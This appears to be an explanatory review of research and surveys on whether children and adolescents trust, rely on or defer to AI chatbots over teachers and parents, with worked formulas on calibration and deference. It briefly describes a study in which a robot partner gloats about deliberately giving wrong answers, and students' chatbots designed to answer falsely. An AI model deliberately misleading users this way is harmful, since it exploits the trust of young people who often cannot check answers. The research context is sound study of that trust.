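# Do Adolescents and Students Defer to Chatbots over Teachers and Parents?

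## Trust, reliance and deference, and when deference is justified

Young people now ask AI chatbots questions they once took to teachers, parents and other adults. Psychologists, education researchers and philosophers have begun to ask how far children and adolescents believe chatbots, and whether that belief matches how often the answers are right. There is little direct evidence on 13- to 17-year-olds. Much of what researchers know comes from studies of young children, university students or older adults, and some of it comes from experiments on advice that predate chatbots.

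Suppose a 14-year-old has a physics homework question about whether a car going round a bend at a steady 40 km/h is accelerating. The teacher told the class that a car at constant speed is not accelerating. The chatbot's answer is yes, because a change of direction counts as acceleration. The student has to choose which answer to write down.

In everyday speech, "trusting the chatbot" can mean several different things. Strictly, *trust* is an attitude, the expectation that a source will give correct and well-meant answers. *Reliance* is the behaviour of asking a source, or acting on its answers, whether or not one trusts it. A student who types a question into a chatbot is relying on it, even if they have a low opinion of it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, and the eight graduate students they interviewed tended to trust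 people more but use AI more.

*Deference* is narrower than trust or reliance. It means adopting a source's answer because the source gave it, in place of one's own judgement or another source's answer. A student who reads the chatbot's explanation, remembers that velocity has a direction and sees why the answer is yes has learned something, not deferred. A student who writes "yes" because they are sure the chatbot knows has deferred. Writing "no" is not necessarily deference to the teacher, because a student who privately believes the chatbot may still write "no" for the person who marks the work. Rakoczy and colleagues (2015) similarly distinguish adopting a view because it seems accurate from going along with it in public in order to be liked.

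*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links deference to seeing the other party as more capable than oneself. On that account, people do not treat a calculator or a clock as an authority in the same sense, because each is a tool for one job. The paper also gives the example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long the cycle has left. Its owner soon learns to allow for the error. The owner's trust is then well calibrated, where *calibration* is the match between how much a user trusts a source and how often that source is right. Calibration is easy in this case because the error is constant and the owner sees it every time. Trust in a chatbot is harder to calibrate because the chatbot takes questions on anything, its accuracy varies by subject, and a student may never find out which answers were wrong.

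*Overreliance* means accepting a source's wrong answers. Counting those alone would flatter a student who rejects everything, so a fairer measure is *discernment*:

discernment = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose a chatbot gives a student twenty answers, fifteen right and five wrong. The student accepts twelve of the right answers (80%) and three of the wrong ones (60%). Discernment is the difference between these rates, here 20 percentage points. A classmate who accepts all twenty answers has zero discernment, as does one who accepts none. The classmate who accepts everything may be well calibrated, correctly believing that the chatbot is right three times in four, and still not know which answers to doubt.

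### What is true and what to do

A *human authority* is a person a young user would ordinarily look to for knowledge or guidance, such as a teacher, parent, counsellor or doctor. Herbel-Eisenmann and Wagner (2009), writing about mathematics classrooms, distinguish being *an* authority, through knowledge of the content, from being *in* authority, through one's position. A teacher is both, relying on knowledge of physics for the claim about the car and on position for the order to hand in the homework on Thursday. A parent's rule that phones stay downstairs after ten rests almost entirely on position. The rule may be unwise, but it can't be false, because it isn't a factual claim.

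*Authority and authority relations in mathematics education*, which draws mainly on one eighth-grade class (students of roughly 13 or 14), describes students as seeing immense authority in their teachers and responding to it without much reflection. So some of what looks like belief in a teacher's mathematics is probably the habit of doing what a teacher asks.

A chatbot has no position in a school or a family, but it can still compete with teachers and parents over what to do as well as what is true. A teenager can ask it whether the phone rule is fair and get a reasoned reply. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested how adults respond to advice on moral dilemmas, using identical wording but attributing it either to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Among people who followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from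 ChatGPT gave its source less moral authority (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6) but found the advice itself more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). So people can follow a chatbot's advice while granting it less moral authority than they would grant a person. This may not apply to a 14-year-old weighing a chatbot's advice against a parent's rule, because the parent can enforce the rule.

### Whom young people believed before chatbots

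Psychologists were measuring how much young people believe adults decades before today's chatbots. They took the idea of an *epistemic authority* from the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski, whose theory of lay epistemics concerns how ordinary people come to treat something as known. An epistemic authority is a source with a decisive influence on what a person accepts as knowledge. Whether a source has this status depends on how the person sees it, so researchers can identify someone's epistemic authorities by asking them.

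Bar-Tal, Raviv and colleagues (1991), in *Perception of epistemic authority and attribution for its choice*, asked children and adolescents aged 9–10, 13–14 and 17–18 which sources they treated as authorities in nine areas of knowledge, and why. Their answers varied by area. Parents' authority declined with age, though they remained a significant source even for the oldest group, while friends' authority on social matters grew. Most strikingly, older participants regarded themselves as an important authority, considerably more than younger ones did. Participants chose sources mainly for their expertise, but they also credited parents and friends with being helpful, and friends with being similar to themselves. Developmental psychologists use the term *selective trust* for choosing whom to believe based on cues like these or on past accuracy.

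Teachers' standing as sources of knowledge fell overall between fourth and twelfth grade, but it stayed relatively stable for formal knowledge, the kind schools teach. Teachers tend to overestimate how much their students see them as an authority.

Whose advice adolescents seek on decisions depends on the subject too. Slagter, van Duijvenvoorde and van den Bos (2026), in *The Social Sources Adolescents Consult for Daily Life Choices*, cite a 1986 study by Sebald in which adolescents took questions about school, money and careers mainly to their parents, and questions about dating, clothes and alcohol mainly to their peers. In their own study, they asked 748 Dutch students aged 11 to 19 which classmates' decisions they would want to know about before making a choice. Friends were the main choice for every type of decision, but for academic choices the older students leaned more towards classmates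 they considered smart.

None of these studies offered a machine as an option, and all of them recorded what young people said about their sources rather than whose answer they accepted when two sources disagreed. But they are evidence that teenagers did not believe adults about everything even before chatbots arrived, since 13-year-olds in 1991 already believed different people about different things.

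### How far advice moves an estimate

Questionnaires capture trust. To see how much advice changes someone's mind, psychologists ask for a numerical estimate, show the person somebody else's, and let the person revise. The result is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student guesses that an adult has 150 bones. The chatbot's answer is 206, and the student settles on 192. The student has moved 42 bones across a gap of 56, which gives the advice a weight of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (copied).

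*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, and examined age as a factor across adulthood rather than in childhood. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than relying on either alone, so moving about halfway is often sensible. But participants were responding to the adviser's description, which may have little to do with the quality of the advice.

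The closest experiments with adolescents used human advisers. Molleman, Kanngiesser and van den Bos (2019), in *Social information use in adolescents*, showed 256 students aged 11 to 15 in Pune, India, pictures of 50 to 60 animals for six seconds and asked how many there were. The students then moved 47.5% of the way towards an unknown adult's estimate and 43.7% of the way towards an unknown peer's, a small but real difference. When Molleman, Ciranka and van den Bos (2022), in *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, ran a similar task with 10- to 20-year-olds in Berlin, older participants gave less weight to a peer's estimate and stayed closer to their own first estimates. This fits the questionnaires, in which adolescents treat themselves more as an authority as they get older, but a peer's influence on guesses about animals is not a reliable measure of a chatbot's influence.

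An average weight can also hide what individuals do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) credits Soll and Larrick with this warning. If three students in ten copy the advice and seven ignore it, the average weight is 0.3, the same as if every student had moved three-tenths of the way toward the advice, but only the three who copied it have deferred outright. The difference between copying and partly adjusting matters for adolescents because the students in Pune copied the other person's number surprisingly often. The measure also needs a first estimate, which a student who goes straight to a chatbot never makes.

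### When the chatbot is the better bet

Back to the car on the bend. The question allows two answers, so if teacher and chatbot disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *c* be the share of questions of this kind that the chatbot gets right, and *t* the teacher's share. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The chatbot is then right and the teacher wrong on a share c(1 − t) of questions, and the reverse happens on t(1 − c). Therefore:

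chance that the chatbot is right when they disagree = c(1 − t) / [c(1 − t) + t(1 − c)]

The same student asks a second yes/no question: will Friday's test, which the teacher wrote, treat a change of direction as acceleration? The accuracies below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Out of 100 questions | Physics (c = 0.9, t = 0.8) | The class's own syllabus (c = 0.6, t = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
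| Both right | 72 | 57 |
| Only the chatbot right | 18 | 3 |
| Only the teacher right | 8 | 38 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Chatbot right when they disagree | 18 of 26, about 69% | 3 of 41, about 7% |

A student who sides with the chatbot about the car and with the teacher about the test is being consistent. Deference can be justified, but it is a mistake when it is based on a source's general reputation instead of its accuracy on the kind of question at hand. If the two sources are equally accurate, the formula gives 50%, and the disagreement is only a reason to look further.

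Teachers and chatbots often make the same errors, for instance when both repeat a common textbook mistake. Suppose the physics accuracies stay the same, but both are wrong together on 8 questions in 100 instead of 2. The chatbot alone is then right on 12 and the teacher alone on 2, so they disagree less often, and when they do, the chatbot is right more often than before, about 86% of the time. But when they agree, they are right about 91% of the time, down from 97% with independent errors, so a student who checks one against the other should feel less reassured by a match.

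When a question has more than two possible answers, the chatbot and the teacher can disagree and both be wrong. This matters little on an easy four-option question. But if a hard one has c = 0.5 and t = 0.4, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, the chatbot is right in about 43% of disagreements, the teacher in 29%, and neither in 29%. The chatbot is more likely to be right than the teacher, but it is still wrong in most disagreements.

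The formula also leaves out the student's own view, and philosophers disagree about how much that view should count. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers *preemptionism*, the position that a reliable authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. If a source reliably beats you, the argument goes, mixing in your own judgement makes the result worse, as it did for the student who stopped at 192 bones. Lange rejects this for AI because users may assume that the system has already taken their reasons into account, and because it shows none of the hesitation that would reveal a human expert's doubts. On Lange's alternative, the *total evidence* view, the system's answer counts as one strong reason among others. A user defers by default to a system with a proven record, but holds back or reconsiders if the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved itself,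 the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something that the system has plausibly not considered. For example, a student may know that the class worksheet defines acceleration, for the time being, as a change in speed.

How much this dispute matters for a 14-year-old depends on how good the student's judgement is. Suppose the student independently arrives at "no", as the teacher did. If students like this one are right 55% of the time on such questions, the chatbot's chance of being right falls only from 69% to 65%. If they are right 70% of the time, it falls to 49%. But a "no" that merely repeats Tuesday's lesson is still the teacher's answer and should not count twice. Beginners are usually closer to the 55% case, where preemptionism is most persuasive, and Lange's conditions require them to notice things they may not know enough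 to notice. Lange has in mind professionals such as doctors and engineers, who already have the skill that careless deference might erode. A student is still acquiring it, so taking even a correct "yes" on faith can defeat the purpose of the homework.

In practice the student doesn't know *c* or *t* and has to guess both for each subject. Experience helps if the student finds out about the errors. The secondary-school students in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) openly discussed the chatbot's false answers during the study and responded by limiting the tasks they used it for. A chatbot can also supply some of the missing information. It can give an *uncertainty signal*, which is anything in the answer or the interface that indicates the answer may be wrong, or a *referral*, which is a suggestion to take the question to a named kind of person, such as the teacher who wrote Friday's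 test.

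## What surveys show about young people's trust in chatbots and adults

In US surveys from 2025 and 2026, most young people would take a question to an adult before a chatbot. The gap is smallest for schoolwork, where 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds would ask a chatbot first. But in the questions described below, pollsters did not ask whose answer a teenager would believe if an adult and a chatbot disagreed, as the teacher and the chatbot do about the car on the bend. They asked about related things, such as how often young people use chatbots or how comfortable they feel talking to them, and the results are easy to mistake for evidence of trust.

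### Whom they would ask first

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) provides the most direct comparison between chatbots and adults. Common Sense Media is a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families and campaigns for children's safety online. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for the report between 18 and 26 March 2026. For each of four topics, the children answered the question "If given the choice, who would you ask or chat with first". They could pick an AI chatbot, a friend, "a trusted adult" (the survey's examples were parents, teachers and counsellors), another person or nobody.

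| Topic | Trusted adult first | Friend first | Chatbot first | Have ever used AI for this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork or homework | 58% | 15% | 23% | about 73% |
| Health or body | 73% | 8% | 12% | about 49% |
| Decisions about the future | 75% | 14% | 5% | about 42% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 32% | 5% | about 32% |

The last column shows shares of all the children, converted from Common Sense Media's figures for AI users, who made up 86% of the sample. About half of the children had used AI for a question about their health or body, but only 12% would go to a chatbot first with such a question. Part of that gap comes from the survey's broad definition of AI, which included the summaries at the top of Google's search results. A 12-year-old who searched for "why do my knees hurt" and read the summary counted as having used AI for health information, perhaps without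 meaning to.

Older children were more likely to say they would ask a chatbot first. For schoolwork, 14% of 9- to 12-year-olds would do so, compared with 25% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds. For health questions, the shares were 9%, 11% and 19%. Among children of any age who used AI daily, 27% would take a health question to a chatbot first and 52% to an adult. It isn't clear from a single survey whether daily use makes children prefer chatbots or whether children who already prefer chatbots use them daily. The age pattern resembles the decline in parents' authority that Bar-Tal and colleagues found in 1991.

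The wording probably favours adults. A child who distrusts their physics teacher can still choose "a trusted adult" with an aunt in mind, and the results don't separate parents from teachers. "First" also refers to the order of asking, so a student who would ask their father, then a chatbot, and write down the chatbot's answer counts as preferring an adult. The question therefore measures whom students intend to rely on, and they could still defer to either the adult or the chatbot.

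*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey by Pew Research Center, a non-partisan US research organisation. Pew surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, from 25 September to 9 October 2025. The teenagers judged whether today's AI would do better or worse than "people whose job it is" at six tasks. Teaching a skill was the only task at which more of them expected AI to do better (34%) than worse (26%), while 24% expected it to do about the same. For making a medical diagnosis, 22% expected AI to do better and 38% worse, and a quarter weren't sure.

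Respondents may have taken teaching a skill to include guitar lessons as well as physics, and a teenager might think AI is the better teacher because it is patient and available late at night, not because it knows more. Even so, in both surveys young people favour chatbots most for learning and much less for medical questions, which looks more like selective trust than blanket trust.

### Use, helpfulness and belief in accuracy

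Most of the widely reported figures are about use. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers used chatbots, 57% had used them to search for information and 54% had used them for schoolwork. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era*, released in August 2026, found that 70% of more than 1,000 US teens used AI for schoolwork. Use may well have risen in the year between the surveys, but Pew asked only about chatbots, so the two figures don't establish by how much.

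Pew also asked how helpful chatbots had been for completing schoolwork. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 26% answered extremely or very helpful, 25% somewhat helpful, and 3% not too or not at all helpful. Among those who had used chatbots for schoolwork, nearly half found them extremely or very helpful, and only about 6% found them of little or no help. These ratings are favorable, but they measure helpfulness rather than accuracy. A student could find an essay outline helpful because it saved an hour, even if one of its dates was wrong, or find a wrong answer helpful because the teacher didn't notice the error.

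The closest question to one about accuracy was a true-or-false item in the Common Sense Media survey, which asked 9- to 17-year-olds whether AI can tell true things from false ones. Of these children, 42% answered "true", 35% answered "false" and 23% didn't know. Common Sense Media counts "false" as correct and concludes that many children overestimate AI. Among children who said they knew a lot about how AI works, only slightly more (37%) answered "false".

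The item is a weak guide to trust, though. A chatbot that answers most factual questions correctly can, in an everyday sense, tell true from false much of the time, so a well-informed 16-year-old could reasonably pick either answer. The choice also doesn't determine what a child does with a particular reply. In the same survey, 77% of AI users agreed that "I usually try to solve it myself before using AI", compared with 65% of daily users. Students who work out their own answer first at least have something to compare with the chatbot's. Only 51% of the children had heard from their school or a teacher that year how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

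Estimates of how many young people use AI for emotional reasons vary even more with the wording of the question. In Pew's survey, 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots to get emotional support or advice. The Jed Foundation (2026), a US non-profit focused on youth suicide prevention, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. Nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. A student who made silly pictures with AI while feeling lonely could be included in the second figure but not the first. Pew also used a nationally representative panel, whereas the foundation drew its students from 21 schools and districts enrolled in its programmes.

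The Jed Foundation's research has produced differing figures for any AI use. Its July preview put any AI use at four in five students, while NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported in October that 90% of the 5,500 surveyed had used a chatbot.

Two surveys that included young adults asked about using AI for mental health. Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental health advice from AI chatbots* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, led by researchers from RAND and other institutions, in which 19.2% had used chatbots for mental health advice. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, conducted in October and November 2025 by the research company Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation, in which 12% used generative AI for their mental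 health. Of those using AI this way, 65% had turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in, so they were not choosing it over a trusted adult.

### The results sorted by question

Two further surveys asked about talking freely and about checking. For *Young People and the Future of Free Expression* (2026), the Knight Foundation, a US funder of journalism and the arts, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed high school students and young adults. Werdmuller's short blog post *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (2026) highlights the survey's finding on chatbots. In England, Born in Bradford's Age of Wonder, a study of teenagers in Bradford, asked about both trust in AI and checking.

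| What the question was about | Survey and ages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use | McClain and colleagues, 13–17 | 54% have used chatbots for schoolwork |
| Use | The Jed Foundation, middle and high school students | Nearly 3 in 5 have used AI when sad, stressed or lonely |
| Helpfulness | McClain and colleagues, 13–17 | 26% found chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork |
| Belief in accuracy | Common Sense Media, 9–17 | 42% think AI can tell true from false; 35% think it can't |
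| Checking | Age of Wonder, teenagers in Bradford | Most never regularly check AI's answers |
| Comfort in talking | Knight Foundation and Ipsos, reported by Werdmuller, chatbot users of high school age | 48% feel freer to speak to chatbots than to people in their lives |
| Performance against professionals | McClain and colleagues, 13–17 | 34% expect AI to teach a skill better than people whose job it is; 26% expect worse |
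| Preference over a trusted adult | Common Sense Media, 9–17 | 23% would ask a chatbot first about schoolwork; 58% an adult |

### When comfort passes for trust

The body of Werdmuller's post correctly reports the Knight Foundation's finding that 48% of high-school-age respondents who used chatbots felt freer to speak to chatbots than to the people in their lives. But the headline describes this as trust, and the summary line beneath it also widens the group to young people who use AI. A reader who sees only the headline would think teenagers had judged chatbots more reliable than their parents and teachers.

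Whether people speak freely depends largely on what they expect to happen afterwards. A 15-year-old who has failed a chemistry test may tell a chatbot rather than their mother because she would be disappointed. Telling her may be hard because her opinion matters most to them. Werdmuller attributes the finding to fear of being judged, which has little to do with who gives the better answer.

Feeling free to speak involves some trust that the listener won't use your words against you, and that trust can also be misplaced. Werdmuller points out that AI companies may be able to analyse the conversations or train on them. In the Common Sense Media survey, 71% of 9- to 17-year-olds thought that what they tell chatbots might be used for training, although only 24% were certain.

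The comparison group in the Knight Foundation's question was also very broad. "The people in their lives" includes classmates and siblings as well as teachers, so a student who fears gossip at school could say yes without ranking a chatbot above any adult. When Common Sense Media named the alternatives, 56% of children would take their feelings or personal problems first to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. These figures don't refute the 48%, since those children were younger on average and not all of them used chatbots, but they make it hard to read the 48% as a general preference for AI over adults.

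### When low trust passes for caution

Participants in Bradford's Age of Wonder study expressed little trust in AI, yet most of them did not regularly check its answers. Neither result alone is enough to conclude that these teenagers are wary of what AI tells them or that they believe all of it.

A student who has low trust in a chatbot but rarely checks its answers may be behaving quite sensibly, because checking takes time and usually finds no error. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten and each check takes five minutes, a student who checks every answer spends an average of 50 minutes for each error found. That would be worthwhile for the dose of a medicine but not for the plot of a film. Students may also skip the check because they never intended to use the answer.

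A student can believe that AI in general makes a lot of mistakes and still copy an answer because it looks fine and the homework is due. Such a student would have low trust in AI but still rely on it too much. To tell the sensible students from the careless ones in Bradford, researchers would need to know which answers the students left unchecked, whether they acted on them and how many were wrong.

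### Income and ethnicity

American surveys disagree about which young people use AI most. In Pew's survey, Black and Hispanic teenagers were more likely than White teenagers to use chatbots. 18% of Black and 16% of Hispanic teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 6% of White teenagers. The share was 20% in households earning less than $30,000 a year, 15% in those earning between $30,000 and $75,000, and 7% in those earning more.

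Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026) reports the reverse. White and Asian teenagers, private-school students and those with college-educated parents used AI most often and for the widest range of purposes, while Black and Hispanic teenagers reported using it less often. The Common Sense Media survey found similar overall rates of use across ethnic and income groups, but more frequent use for schoolwork among Black and Latino children. Differences in how the surveys define AI and recruit participants could explain some of the conflict. Until researchers ask comparable samples the same questions, any claim that richer or poorer teenagers use AI more will depend on which survey is cited.

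Opinions of chatbots also differ by race and ethnicity. In the Pew data, 38% of Black teenagers, 32% of Hispanic teenagers and 22% of White teenagers had found chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork. Higher use among Black and Hispanic teenagers explains only part of the gap. Among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, the shares were roughly 63%, 52% and 45%.

The groups that use AI most don't seem to have turned away from adults, at least from what children report in the Common Sense Media survey. Among AI users in households earning under $50,000, 49% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 28% in households earning $100,000 or more. But when all the children named whom they would ask first about schoolwork, nearly the same share chose a chatbot at every income level (24%, 22% and 23%, from lowest to highest). Black children used AI for health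 questions and advice about the future more than White children did, yet they were the group most likely to take their feelings to a trusted adult first, at 68% compared with 56% of White children.

### What parents know

Parents underestimate how many teenagers use chatbots. In Pew's survey, 64% of the teenagers reported using them, but only 51% of the parents thought their teen did. Another 18% said no, 28% weren't sure and 4% had never heard of chatbots. The share who weren't sure is larger than the 13-point gap, so much of the gap may come from parents who don't know rather than parents who wrongly believe their teen doesn't use chatbots.

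The gap between teens' chatbot use and their parents' awareness of it may be widest in lower-income households. Teens in these households did more of their schoolwork with chatbots, but higher-income parents were more likely to report that their teen used chatbots. Parents in households earning under $30,000 were also less likely to have talked with their teen about chatbots (43%, compared with 56% of those earning $75,000 or more).

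In Pew's survey, 58% of parents were comfortable with their teen getting help with schoolwork from a chatbot, but only 18% were comfortable with their teen getting emotional support or advice from one. In the survey led by RAND, nearly two-thirds of the 12- to 21-year-olds who had sought mental health advice from chatbots had told no one. Parents can't correct bad advice they don't know about, even if their teenager would have believed them.

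Comparisons of trust between generations are less exact. McClain and colleagues note that teenagers, like American adults in earlier Pew research, generally expect AI to do worse than people across a range of tasks. This is evidence against the idea that growing up with chatbots has made teenagers credulous, though their general expectations about AI may not carry over to the answers they receive. Some children think they know more about AI than adults do. Asked what people their age know about it that adults may not, one participant in the Common Sense Media survey answered, "I know how to work it better than my parents". A child who thinks this may discount a parent's warning about chatbots while still taking the parent's advice on nearly everything else.

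### Who paid, and who answered

Pew Research Center takes no policy positions and gets most of its money from the Pew Charitable Trusts. Five foundations, including the Bezos Family Foundation and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, and two individual donors supported Common Sense Media's survey. Common Sense Media lobbies for rules on children's technology and has rated chatbots an "unacceptable risk" for teenagers' mental health support. The Jed Foundation previewed its findings at a briefing for congressional staff and policymakers. The Knight Foundation published its own research with Ipsos.

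There is no sign that any of the sponsors altered a number. A sponsor's interests are more likely to influence which questions it asks and how it labels the answers. For example, Common Sense Media reports that 29% of young AI users show at least one sign of "AI dependency", and it counts finding it "somewhat hard" to give up AI for a month as a sign. Many people would find it somewhat hard to give up search engines for a month, but few would call that dependency.

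Low participation is a bigger worry. Pew and Common Sense Media both reached young people through parents who had already joined a survey panel. The response rates were 1.2% for Pew and 4% for Common Sense Media, counting everyone who declined at any stage, from joining the panel to answering the survey. Both organisations weighted their results to match the population on characteristics such as age and ethnicity. Weighting can't correct the results if families who answer surveys are closer, or more at ease with technology, than families with the same characteristics who don't. A 10-year-old who has just received the questionnaire from a parent may also choose "a trusted adult" to be polite.

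Even with a perfect sample and candid answers, a survey couldn't measure how well students spot a chatbot's errors, because they can't report the ones they missed. A student who has unknowingly copied five wrong answers will say, in good faith, that the chatbot has never given them a wrong answer.

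## How children and students choose between a machine and a person

Experimenters who plant the errors themselves don't have to rely on students to report them. Developmental psychologists have worked this way for about twenty years, mostly with children too young to fill in a questionnaire. They let a child see who has been right before, then ask whom the child believes when people disagree. Some have since replaced one of the people with a robot or a voice assistant. Researchers who study teenagers and chatbots have more often asked participants to rate advice, so the cleanest experiments on whom young people believe have been done with 4-year-olds.

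### The selective-trust experiment

*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic version of the experiment, which has two stages. First, a child hears two people name familiar objects. One gets every name right, while the other gets them wrong, for example by calling a ball a shoe. Then the experimenter produces an object the child has never seen. One person calls it a "blick", the other calls it a "dax", and the child has to decide what it is called.

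These experiments use made-up names such as "blick" so that children can't answer from memory and can only go by who used the word. Choosing the accurate informant's word is therefore a clear case of deference, and it is justified because someone who knows the names of familiar things probably knows other names too. Preschoolers choose that word more often than the 50% expected from guessing. But from the age of 4 they also favour informants who are older, stronger, more familiar or nicer, even though strength doesn't indicate how many words someone knows.

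Many experiments with machines change the second stage. Each child meets only one informant, either a machine or a person, and the researchers compare how readily the two groups accept new names. The comparison shows how much children trust each informant alone, but not which one they would choose if the two disagreed. Even if 80% of children accept an accurate robot's word and 80% accept an accurate adult's, every child might still side with the adult in a direct disagreement.

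### Preschoolers and robots

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, used this one-informant design with 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5. Each child watched a robot or an adult name familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly, and then heard the same informant name new ones. Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate adult. Older children distrusted the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate adult about equally, but younger children trusted the inaccurate robot less than the inaccurate adult.

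Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, divided 180 Chinese preschoolers, just over 4 years old on average, into six groups, each with an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or person. The children trusted the voice assistant and the robot if they had been accurate and distrusted them if they had not. They kept trusting the person even after that person had repeatedly given wrong names.

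So in both experiments young children forgave errors by a person but not by a machine. This may be reasonable, because a 3-year-old has heard adults name thousands of things correctly, and a few odd answers are weak evidence against that record. The same few answers from a robot may be nearly everything the child knows about robots.

Children can also prefer an accurate robot's answer to that of a person who contradicts it. When Chinese 4- to 6-year-olds heard a robot and a person disagree, they generally preferred whichever had been accurate before, most clearly on questions about what objects are called. Their choices were less consistent on questions about physical science.

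These findings don't transfer easily to teenagers using chatbots. The preschoolers could spot the bad informant because they already knew what a ball was, but a 14-year-old who asks a chatbot about acceleration usually doesn't know the answer.

### Scepticism at school age

*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 168 US children aged 4 to 7, and 168 adults for comparison, played a word-guessing game over a video call. In each round, participants saw a strange object and three made-up names for it. A partner, either a small humanoid robot or a young woman, suggested a name. The participant then picked one and learned straight away who had been right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

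After its errors, the partner admitted the mistake to some participants, admitted it and apologised to others, and gloated to the rest that it had given the wrong name on purpose.

Older children trusted their partner less than younger children or adults did, and they became even more sceptical after errors. Trust fell fastest when the partner gloated. Children, especially the older ones, were the only players who rejected the gloating partner's help. In this game, rejecting the partner's suggestion works better than ignoring it, because it leaves two names to guess from instead of three and raises the chance of being right from a third to a half.

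But scepticism doesn't show that a child can tell good advice from bad. A child who doubted the partner from the start would have rejected correct answers in the first four rounds and benefited only in the last four. The older children also kept trusting for longer when the robot apologised, though an apology from the woman had no such effect. The robot's apology didn't lead to better advice, since every later suggestion was also wrong.

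Other work suggests that children don't simply become warier of machines as they grow up. Flanagan and colleagues cite Wang, Tong and Danovitch (2019) among studies suggesting that people may consider technologies such as search engines more reliable than humans because the technologies have more information available. Hoehl and colleagues found that older children were less likely than younger ones to treat machines as human, but more likely to trust the information machines gave. The two patterns are compatible if children first expect machines to be well informed and then lose that confidence when they see machines fail.

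Health questions show more clearly how much children's choice between a chatbot and a person depends on who the person is. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their health, offering two options at a time. Children chose a doctor over a chatbot in 98% of responses and a doctor over an unspecified grown-up in 96%. But they chose the grown-up over the chatbot in only 60%, or 75 children to 50.

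That is a much narrower lead than trusted adults had on health questions in the Common Sense Media survey (73% to 12%). The wording may explain much of the difference, since a child asked about "a trusted adult" might think of their mother, while "a grownup" could be anyone. The survey also offered more than two options. In the Michigan study, 38% of children explaining their choice between the grown-up and the chatbot mentioned the source's credibility, and 19% mentioned their relationship or comfort with the person. As in the survey, none of the children had to choose between two conflicting answers.

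Adolescents made a similar distinction in *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), a study in which they imagined how AI might help them manage their health. They pictured using AI to analyse their symptoms, but strongly preferred to get a final diagnosis from a human doctor. They also expected to ask AI how to start difficult conversations with adults, so they saw consulting it as a possible step towards talking to a person.

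In interviews for *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), which covers AI in classrooms from kindergarten to twelfth grade, students thought they would trust human teachers over AI, while many teachers worried that students would trust AI more. One teacher with 15 years' experience said that when a teacher divides a class into groups, students may suspect the teacher of just keeping the troublemakers apart, and might find an AI's grouping fairer. Those students would be trusting the AI more because they thought it was impartial than because they thought it was knowledgeable.

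### What children build when they want a chatbot to be trusted

Asking children to build a chatbot shows what they think a trustworthy one is like. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which 115 learners aged roughly 7 to 18 built chatbots. The learners wrote a purpose and rules and set four sliders, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high). At the lowest confidence setting, the chatbot hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", and at the highest it stated its answer flatly. The transparency slider controlled how openly the chatbot explained its sources and limits.

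| Builders | Number of chatbots | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school, about 7–9 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle school, 10–13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school, 14–18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The high-school students made their chatbots sound less certain and explain themselves more than the middle-school students did. The gap in confidence was wider for chatbots meant to help with schoolwork (2.69 for middle school and 2.13 for high school). The younger students may have seen sounding sure as part of being trustworthy.

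Middle-school students built 34 hobby chatbots. Five gave false answers on purpose, and another five gave nonsense or drifted off topic. One student had designed one of their two chatbots to be wrong, but considered both "pretty trustworthy" because each did what it was meant to do. If such a child says they trust a chatbot, an adult could easily assume that the child believes its answers.

Another student better understood that a confident tone can mislead. The student turned confidence "way up" for a chatbot that always gave wrong answers, because it had to seem sure of them, but chose medium confidence for the schoolwork chatbot so that it would accept correction. This student was in the younger group, so age alone doesn't determine who understands the risk.

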